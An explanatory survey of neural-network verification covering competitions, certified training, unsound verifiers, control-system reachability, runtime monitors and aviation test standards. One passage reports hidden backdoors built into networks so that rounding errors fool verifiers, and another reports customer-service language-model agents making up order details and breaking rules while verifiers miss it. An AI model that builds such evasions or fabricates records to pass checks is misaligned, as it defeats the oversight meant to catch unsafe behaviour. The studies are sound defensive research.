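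Whether a tool can verify a network seems to depend mostly on how many inputs can vary, how far they can vary, and how many units remain undecided as a result. Tools can cover a complete range of states when there are few inputs. The cersyve benchmark involves checking a safety certificate for a control system over the system's whole bounded state space, and three tools solved all 12 instances. These systems have only two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

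An image has thousands of values, so proofs about image networks usually cover a small neighbourhood of one image. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre indoors, and the network has to keep recognising the same object. Several tools solved 99 of the 100 instances. At 20 metres per second, the braking car travels a hundredth of a millimetre in half a millionth of a second. An engineer would need about 50,000 proofs of this width to cover one metre of its approach in a single scene.

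### Certified training

People can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of error, on a set of examples. Certified training also reduces the loss that the bounds permit anywhere in a neighbourhood of each example. One method, MTL-IBP, minimises a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α)·*L*ₐ + α·*L*_b

where *L*ₐ is the loss on the worst nearby picture that an attack finds, *L*_b is the loss calculated from interval bounds, and α sets the balance. The true worst loss lies between *L*ₐ and *L*_b, because the attack may miss the worst picture and the bounds may be too wide.

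Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with this method for the competition. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. In the table, standard accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved robustness. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and TinyImageNet has 200.

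| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

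Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (4.99 per cent) timed out. Running these tasks alone until they timed out, one after another on one computer, would take about 35 days.

The gap between standard and certified accuracy has two causes. Some pictures have a counterexample, so the network isn't robust there. For others, the verifier ran out of time, so the answer is unknown. In the first two rows, widening the network raised standard accuracy by almost two points but lowered certified accuracy by almost six. Timeouts rose by nearly eight points, enough to account for the whole drop. The wide network may therefore be just as robust as the normal one, but harder to verify.

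Certified training also reduces accuracy. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas networks trained for a change of 8/255 manage about 57 per cent. This loss may be avoidable. Albarghouthi's textbook describes a theorem that, for any network, another network exists that computes nearly the same function and can be verified with plain intervals. But the construction is likely to produce an exponentially large network, so the theorem does not yet help with training.

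### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can itself have bugs. Agate, which came last in the 2026 competition, gave 955 answers that the organisers counted as wrong. According to its developer, a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors do little harm, because anyone can run the network on a false counterexample and see that it is wrong. A false proof is more dangerous, because nobody can refute it by running the network once.

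The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so its count of wrong answers is a lower limit on the true number. ACT, for example, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while the overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they found counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs an independent check.

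SobolBox is an even clearer example of how a tool can be unsound despite having few recorded errors. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer states that such answers are unsound, yet the competition counted only two of the tool's answers as wrong.

Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU uses formulas whose answers are known in advance, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, and their own tool's only wrong answer in the main track was on that benchmark. A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users could then rely on a verifier written by AI,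 such as vibecheck, without trusting its code.

### When rounding makes a proof false

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. A computer that works from left to right therefore gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

whereas the exact answer is 1. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. The order of additions in a real network can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of pictures processed together. Some systems vary the order from run to run.

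A verifier can allow for all its own rounding errors and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues call a tool theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact result, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network can produce. They prove that the usual interval methods are not practically sound if the deployed network can do its additions in any order.

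To show the consequences, they put hidden backdoors into a network that recognises handwritten digits. A small group of weights forms a sum like the one above, and the result switches the backdoor on or off. One version of the network classified 98.11 per cent of digits correctly in double precision but only 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another version, run on a graphics processor, was just as accurate when it classified ten pictures at a time, but its accuracy dropped to 0.11 per cent when it classified one at a time.

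Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Every verifier missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of additions, every verifier caught the easiest and missed the hardest. The hardest never switched on in any of the eight environments tested, but a practically sound verifier would still have to report it. These networks were designed as attacks, so the experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates proofs about networks that people train in good faith.

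Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both situations with a different type of certificate. Let the margin *m*(*x*) be the difference between the highest score and another label's score, and let *L* be a proven limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. The network is robust within a distance ε if

*m*(*x*) > *L*·ε

for every other label. This takes milliseconds to check, and researchers have recently applied it to networks with a billion parameters. Since *L* is usually much larger than necessary, one might expect the surplus to absorb any rounding errors.

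For three normally trained networks, the certificates nearly always held. Murray found false certificates only for changes to a picture of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the usual distances found none among the certified test pictures. He then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The addition and subtraction cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in single precision. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures. For at least 24 of these, a nearby picture received a different label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

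Murray's repair keeps *L* but requires the margin to exceed *L*·ε plus an upper bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the neighbourhood. The new certifier rejected every certificate he had refuted. It lost little certified accuracy, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss. The theory behind the repair was checked in Rocq (formerly Coq), but the certifier is an unverified Python program. It covers only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and its guarantees depend on the chip rounding each operation in the standard way.

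No fix for rounding errors yet works for every tool and chip. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations in the deployed network and having the verifier follow the same order and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to limit. Both would restrict how engineers can run the network. Murray's results suggest that rounding is a minor concern for an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, but it matters much more when the network comes from somebody with a reason to deceive the verifier.

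### Attempts on language models

The competition's main language benchmark, safeNLP, uses two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generate variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. A language model turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains all these lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in the box.

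The two leading tools solved each of the 1,080 instances within 20 seconds, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to 662. The proofs cover only the classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, and not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new phrasing may fall outside the box of inputs that was checked, so a proof does not cover every sentence with the same meaning. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The benchmark does not test the chatbot's replies.

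*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) deals with the text a language model generates. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities, which can express properties such as "the model produces a forbidden word within ten steps with a probability below 1 per cent". At each step, the model chooses one token, which is a word or part of a word. With 50,000 possible tokens, ten steps allow about 10⁴⁷ different texts for a single prompt. Keeping only the three most likely tokens at each step would reduce this to 59,049, which a model checker can explore easily. But the result would leave out every text that contains any other token, and it would apply only to that prompt.

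Another approach is to bound the language model's outputs directly. ZonoGPT (2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, is described in its title as a step towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a tool uses to calculate bounds. Tighter bounds would help with any property that can be written as a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs. For images, the input set can be described as "no pixel changes by more than ε". Sentences have no equally simple equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

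## What changes when the network acts in a closed loop

In the braking car, each output of the network changes the car's speed and therefore the network's next input image. Whether the car hits a pedestrian depends on dozens of outputs in a row. To prove the 5-metre property, a verifier has to analyze the network and the vehicle together over time.

### Reachability over time

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get into. It works with whole sets of states:

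1. Take the set of permitted starting states, such as every distance from 50 to 60 metres and every speed from 18 to 20 metres per second.
2. Calculate a range that contains every action the network can choose from any state in the set.
3. Push the set and the range through the equations of motion, allowing for every permitted disturbance. The result is a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later.
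4. Check that this new set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

The calculated sets of reachable states are usually larger than the true ones. If they contain no unsafe state, the property holds up to the last step. An unsafe state in these sets may be one the system can really reach, or it may be there only because the calculation was too loose.

The bounds can loosen very quickly. Suppose a car is *x* metres from the middle of its lane, and at each step a network steers it halfway back, so its action is −*x*/2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the middle is within a thousandth of a metre after ten steps. A simple tool puts *x* between −1 and 1 and the action between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two ranges to get −1.5 to 1.5, because it doesn't track that the action always opposes the offset. Each step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten steps the tool can only guarantee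 that the car is within about 58 metres of the middle.

Better tools track how the action depends on the state, which eliminates the error in this example. With a real network, some error remains at every step and carries into the next.

A tool can also treat *T* steps as one very deep network, with *T* copies of the controller joined by the equations of motion, and split it into cases. If *n* ReLU units are undecided at each step, there are up to

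2^(*nT*)

cases. Ten undecided units give at most 1,024 cases for a single decision. A car that makes ten decisions a second and takes 2.5 seconds to stop makes 25 of them, which gives up to 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. Good bounds settle most cases early, as they do for single networks, but the worst case now grows with time as well as with the size of the network.

### The 2026 results for neural controllers

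ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round for neural controllers, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The controllers take at most 12 meaningful numbers as input, not images. They have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers analyse in isolation.

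In the benchmark most like the braking car, a car ahead suddenly slows down, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, each in less than four seconds. But the following car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second, so the proofs cover a very narrow set of situations.

Other benchmarks were much harder:

- A drone with 12 state variables has to reach a set height and stay there. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, cut the starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide.
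- A cart has to balance a pole, with a new decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. That makes 500 steps. Only CORA produced a proof, after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width.
- A spacecraft has to obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. No tool proved this for the full starting set. CORA's simulations looked stable while its calculated set grew out of control.

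The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, and the tools solved nearly the same instances, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Training controllers to be robust made a bigger difference, reducing CORA's verification time on one robot task from 412 seconds for an ordinary controller to 2.3 seconds.

Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how the tool models its timing. On a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same weights. The results differ because immrax models a network that adjusts its output continuously, while the other three model one that acts 20 times a second.

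### Proofs without a time limit

The ARCH-COMP properties cover fixed periods, from less than a second to 40 seconds. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, remove this limit by dividing the work between a network verifier and a theorem prover. Write *N* for the network, *S* for the ordinary software around it, *W* for the physical world and Φ for the safety property. The engineer looks for a property ψ of the network alone such that

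ψ(*N*) holds, and for every function *f*, if ψ(*f*) then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*))).

This is the assume-guarantee rule with ψ as the assumption. The network verifier proves the first half, and the theorem prover proves the second without using the network's weights.

Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the sensor that measures the car's sideways position is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading *s*₁ and the previous reading *s*₀, and the software adds its output *c* to the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is that, whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

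|*c* + 2*s*₁ − *s*₀| < 1.25.

In other words, *c* has to be within 1.25 of *s*₀ − 2*s*₁. If the sensors were perfect and *c* were exactly *s*₀ − 2*s*₁, the new velocity would cancel the car's offset and the current wind, and the next position would equal the change in the wind, which is at most 1. Sensor errors add at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the network's deviation adds less than 1.25. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the middle of the road. Its next reading is below 3.25, so the same argument applies at every later step.

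Daggitt and colleagues proved the safety theorem in four theorem provers. They also proved that a medical device with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time in a continuous-time model. In an earlier result of this kind, a team that also included Samuel Teuber had joined the two halves of the proof by hand. Unless the theorem prover rechecks the network verifier's result, the verifier and its rounding errors become part of the trusted base.

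The method requires a ψ that people can write down. Here they can, because the network has two inputs and an engineer can work out from the physics how it should respond to them. For a network that takes camera images, ψ would have to describe pedestrians in terms of pixels.

### Which errors matter

A network can make many mistakes without endangering the car. Suppose the braking car travels at 20 metres per second and takes ten pictures a second, so it moves 2 metres between pictures. It keeps braking once the network reports an obstacle. If the network misses a pedestrian 80 metres away, the car still takes 24 more pictures before it is too late to stop. The network would fail a specification that forbids every misclassification, even though this error is harmless.

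The opposite also happens, because errors that seem small can persist. Suppose the network recognises pedestrians only within 36 metres. The car then has three chances to react in time, at 36, 34 and 32 metres, because braking at 30 metres leaves exactly 5, which is too close. Suppose also that the network misses 5 per cent of pictures in this range. If the misses are independent, all three chances fail in one approach out of 8,000. But the three pictures look almost the same, and low sun that hides the pedestrian in one will probably hide them in the next two. If misses always come together, the car breaks the 5-metre rule in one approach out of 20, even though the accuracy per picture is the same.

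The search method of Dreossi and colleagues looks for the errors that matter to the whole system. One program analyses the vehicle and the controller, and another analyses the network:

1. The first program simulates the car with an imaginary perfect classifier, then with one that is always wrong. If the car crashes even with the perfect classifier, no network can help. If it is safe even with the wrong one, the network does not matter. The remaining situations form the region of uncertainty.
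2. The second program translates this region into pictures, samples them systematically and looks for misclassifications.
3. The first program simulates the car with each misclassification it receives. If the car violates the property, the search has found a real counterexample. If not, the program updates the region and the search continues.

The property is a formula in signal temporal logic, which assigns each simulation a number measuring how far it stayed from violating the property. The search can then look for simulations with lower numbers. Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to braking systems that used the AlexNet and Inception-v3 classifiers, and to a car in a driving simulator.

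This method searches for failures, and Dreossi and colleagues do not expect it to prove that such systems are safe. The two imaginary classifiers may also miss part of the dangerous region. A classifier that is right about an empty road and then misses a pedestrian is more dangerous than one that is always wrong, because the one that is always wrong brakes on the empty road, so the car may already be slow when the pedestrian steps out.

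### Generated pictures in place of a camera

Reachability analysis of a neural network controller that takes camera images as input needs a generative model that turns distances and speeds into images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) joined such a model to the controller's network. The combined network maps states to actions, and existing tools can analyse it.

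Their system steers an aircraft along a runway and must keep it within 10 metres of the centre line. A network uses a picture from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it points. To make the proof feasible, the researchers reduced colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16. They also replaced their first picture generator with a smaller network that imitates it, as described in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). The verifier has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, two for the state and two for other variation in the picture. The training pictures came from a flight simulator, so the proof covers the output of a network that imitates a generator of simulated pictures.

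Cai and colleagues also created a braking benchmark, in which a simulated car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, used the same benchmark with a new verification procedure and a new kind of generator.

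| Generator | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a violation | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the greyscale benchmark, forward analysis alone proved safe 2,208 cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Tighter bounds and finer splitting added another 551. The tool also works backwards, calculating which states could lead to a collision in the remaining time and then showing that the car cannot be in any of them. This proved 3,774 cells safe, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe. About a third of the cells contain a violation, and in some of these the car may start too close to the obstacle and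 too fast for any controller to stop it.

The older generator, a GAN (generative adversarial network), varies its pictures with random numbers that have no physical meaning, so no one can tell which lighting or weather a proof for every value of those numbers covers. The newer generator, a stochastic world model, varies its pictures with physical quantities such as lighting, each within a stated range. These quantities can change at every step, so a proof covers glare that lasts for the whole approach, but it also has to cover light that flickers 20 times a second, which makes the property harder to prove.

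On a scale where 1 means identical to the simulator's pictures, the greyscale GAN's pictures score 0.449 and the colour world model's score 0.823. The only complete result is therefore for the less realistic pictures. Almost all the undecided colour cells have not been analysed yet, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

Verification also required changing the network that estimates distances from the colour pictures. The original network uses attention and has an average error of 0.17 metres, but the tool could verify only 10 cells in about 10 GPU-hours. The replacement has an average error of 0.38 metres, and the tool verified 120 cells in the same time. Engineers who need a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

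Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested the model only on simulated images. The proof therefore applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images match the camera's.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

The main response to these limits is to verify the system around the network rather than the network itself. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex architecture. The learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified when it detects danger.

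For the braking car, the fallback is full braking. Let δ be the time between checks and *a* the largest acceleration the learned controller can command. The monitor lets that controller act for one more step only if

*d* − *v*δ − *a*δ²/2 − (*v* + *a*δ)²/(2*b*) > 5.

The first three terms give the smallest possible distance after the step, and the last term on the left is the longest possible stopping distance from there. If the condition holds, the car can still stop in time after the step, whatever the network does. If it fails, the monitor brakes immediately, and the previous check guarantees that the car will stop in time. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with ten checks a second, *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, the monitor takes over at about 32.5 metres.

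This proof holds for any network, including a faulty or malicious one. It also holds for unlimited time, provided the car starts in a state from which it can stop.

It is difficult to observe everything the monitor needs. It needs the distance and the speed, with a known limit on the error in each. It also needs the road's grip, because on a wet road *b* might fall to 5. The car then needs 40 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 8 reacts far too late. If the obstacle can move, the condition must also include its speed.

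The monitor also needs a distance measurement that doesn't depend on the unproved network, or it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. A radar can measure distances without classifying images, but someone still has to decide which echoes should stop the car. If every echo does, the car may brake for a drain cover. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their operating conditions no longer hold, but this helps only when the component can detect the problem.

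Monitors work best when the important quantities are easy to measure. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes 20 written requirements for a robot arm designed to catch space debris, covering, for example, collisions and grip force. The monitors detected the faults that researchers deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

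Some systems, such as drones in flight, have no fallback as simple as stopping a car. For drones that inspect mines, where there is no GPS signal, engineers had to develop a way for the drone to retrace its path and land safely. That fallback depends on sensors and software that can also fail.

### When blocking unsafe actions is not enough

Software agents based on language models seem well suited to monitoring, because a program can inspect each action before it happens. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that checks blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents. They ran two small open models through 2,970 attempts at simulated tasks for an airline and a shop. In some versions, a verifier could reject an action and prompt the agent for another.

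Agents with a verifier completed only 0 to 5.3 per cent of tasks both correctly and within the rules, compared with 0 to 2.6 per cent for agents without one. In many other tasks, agents reached the right result after breaking a rule. This happened in about a fifth of attempts in three of the four combinations of model and setting, even when the verifier was given the rules.

The 94 per cent is from the shop tasks with the larger model. An audit of all attempts in this group, with and without a verifier, found that the agent had made up customer or order details in 93.7 per cent of them. A likely reason is that the verifier could not observe the relevant fact. It was a language model reading text, and Sah and colleagues report that such verifiers struggle to tell whether an identifier came from the records or was made up by the agent. They propose, but did not test, a conventional program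 that rejects any identifier that does not appear earlier in the session.

The experiment provides little evidence about monitors that engineers have proved correct, and larger models might recover better after a rejection. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. They also note that the guarantees of current monitors cover only single actions or short sequences.

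The car's monitor also checks single steps, but its condition ensures that each safe step is followed by another safe one, so the whole trip is safe. However, a car that never drives also satisfies the 5-metre property. Similarly, an agent that gives up after every rejection is safe but leaves the customer's request undone.

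## How critical points are chosen and what checking them shows

When engineers can neither prove a property for every input nor rely on a monitor, they check critical points. These are inputs, states or scenarios chosen because a failure there seems likely to happen or to cause serious harm. In ordinary software, the code is a good guide to where those points are.

### Boundaries, branches and hazards

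Suppose the braking car's controller contains this rule:

brake if (the network reports an obstacle and the distance is below 31 metres) or the driver presses the pedal.

A tester can see from the rule that behaviour changes at 31 metres, and so tries 30.9, 31 and 31.1. This method, called boundary-value testing, catches common mistakes such as writing "at most" instead of "below". The program runs the same instructions at 12 and 17 metres, so if the rule works at 12 metres, it almost certainly works at 17.

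Testers can also measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which engineers call structural coverage. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, demands more coverage when a failure would have worse consequences. At level C, every statement has to run in at least one test. At level B, every decision also has to come out both true and false. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests achieve this for the braking rule:

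| Network reports obstacle | Distance below 31 m | Pedal pressed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

Testing every combination would take eight tests for a rule with three conditions and more than a million for a rule with 20. MC/DC needs as few as 21 tests for the larger rule, but it leaves most combinations untested.

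Coverage measures only code that exists. If nobody wrote a rule for a broken distance sensor, tests can cover every line without revealing the gap. DO-178C therefore requires engineers to derive tests from written requirements and use coverage to check those tests. Hazard analysis helps find missing requirements. Engineers start from an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work backwards to events that could cause it, such as a dirty lens or worn brakes.

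Boundary tests and structural coverage rely on a program's structure to show where its behaviour changes. Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *Verification of the learned model* that the structure of a machine learning system does not show this, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

### Neuron coverage

The program that runs a trained network is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Almost any input picture makes the program run every line of its code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent structural coverage.

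The closest equivalent in a neural network to a branch in ordinary code is a ReLU unit switching on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network applies the same linear formula, much as ordinary code runs the same instructions for all inputs between two boundaries. But even a small network can have far too many on/off patterns to test, and nobody can tell from the patterns which ones matter for recognising a pedestrian.

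Neuron coverage is a much cheaper measure. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A tiny network shows how little a high score can mean:

max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0) + max(*x*₂, 0)

Without its third unit, Bollig's maximum network still returns the correct output, 3, for the input (3, 2), which activates both remaining units. This one test gives full neuron coverage, but the reduced network is wrong for every negative *x*₂. For (−5, −2), it returns 0 instead of −2.

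Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified standard attack algorithms, which search for inputs that a network gets wrong, to also seek inputs that activate more neurons. As coverage rose, the test suites found fewer defects, the inputs looked less natural, and the networks' answers became more biased towards particular labels.

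Other researchers proposed finer criteria, such as dividing each neuron's output range into sections or adapting MC/DC to layers of neurons. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues reviewed this work in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) and concluded that structural coverage correlates only weakly with defects. They attribute this to neurons lacking the clear meaning that variables have in ordinary code. The criteria can still help generate varied tests, but *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics as a weakness of testing.

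Structural analysis remains useful for the ordinary code around a network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a standard bug finder on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The tool reported memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and many unchecked operations for releasing memory. The unchecked operations could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights.

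### Test pictures, scenarios and adaptive search

To check the network itself, developers usually start with a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that they keep out of training. A test set drawn from normal driving contains few unusual situations, so engineers add scenarios in which they expect trouble. Simulation lets them include crashes and rare weather at little cost. But Bensalem and colleagues warn that photo-realistic images may still differ from real ones.

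Adaptive search uses the result of each test to choose the next. Dreossi and colleagues, for example, use it to look for misclassifications that cause a crash. Adaptive search is usually much better at finding failures than a fixed list of tests. But if it finds none, the result is hard to interpret. The search hasn't covered every case, and its tests aren't a random sample, so they give no direct estimate of how often the system fails.

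Searches also waste effort on pictures that no camera would take. Distribution-aware testing uses a generative model, trained on real pictures, to estimate how probable a test picture is and keep the search among plausible ones. Bensalem and colleagues think this finds more meaningful faults but still gives no guarantee. The model could give a scene missing from its training pictures, such as an overturned lorry, as low a probability as random noise. The method would then discard a picture that engineers need to test.

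### What EASA asks for

For learned components, aviation regulators focus on coverage of the conditions of use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared range of conditions in which a component will work, such as altitudes, speeds and weather. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* requires test data that cover the whole ODD and are sufficiently complete and representative. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants also have to measure performance on independent data and quantify how well the model generalises to new inputs.

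The guidance suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes but does not specify how an applicant shows that the coverage is complete. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a strict rule in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They divide each variable into bins and require at least one test in every combination of bins that is physically possible and relevant to safety.

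The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 options). These give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by using a single bin for the previous advice and a single bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which their scenarios held fixed.

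Their earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered only 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36 per cent, with an average of about 300 rows in each. The researchers then removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically or were too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. That left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.62 per cent. The low figures are unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the method does list the missing cases.

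Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction discards no combination relevant to safety, but this is doubtful for two of the steps. First, the previous advice is an input to the system, so a test with one previous piece of advice may miss an error that occurs with another. Second, if the aircraft are moving apart, wrong advice could turn one of them back towards the other, so an engineer would need to rule out such advice before excluding these cases.

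Even complete coverage would mean only one test per combination. Stefani and colleagues call complete coverage necessary but not sufficient, because testing a region does not show that the system behaves correctly throughout it. Each added variable also multiplies the number of combinations, as in model checking.

The European rules are still changing. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

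The industry standard for learned components, ED-324, was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, and EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration started with a level D case, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them.

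### The volume of certified regions

A proof of local robustness covers a whole region around a picture, so it seems to provide far more coverage than a test. The size of that region is easy to calculate for the CIFAR-10 pictures used in the certified-training experiments. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If each number may change by up to 2/255, the region is a box with sides of length 4/255. Its share of the whole space is at most

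(4/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³.

Even if a verifier proved robustness for 10,000 pictures and the boxes around them didn't overlap, the boxes would fill only about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the space. If we count only the pictures that an ordinary image file can store, with 256 possible values per number, the share is about 10⁻⁵²⁴⁷.

One objection is that almost all of this space is noise. A picture with random pixel values looks like television static, and no camera on a road will take one. The network's answers to such pictures don't matter, so measuring the gap by share of the total volume greatly exaggerates it.

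The objection is right, but it narrows the whole space to "the pictures a car might encounter", and nobody has a formula for that set. Engineers know it only through the pictures they have collected. Khlaaf and Ryan make the same point about robustness proofs, arguing that nobody can list all the points near which a classifier should give a constant answer, because nobody can predict all future inputs.

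The boxes are also small compared with the differences between real pictures. Suppose a camera photographs a motionless scene twice, and sensor noise makes each of the 3,072 numbers differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/255. If the noise is normally distributed, a single number stays within 2/255 with a probability of 95.45 per cent. If the differences are also independent, the probability that every number does so is

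0.9545³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁶².

The second photograph would therefore almost certainly fall outside the box around the first. The network would probably still classify it correctly, but the proof would not apply to it.

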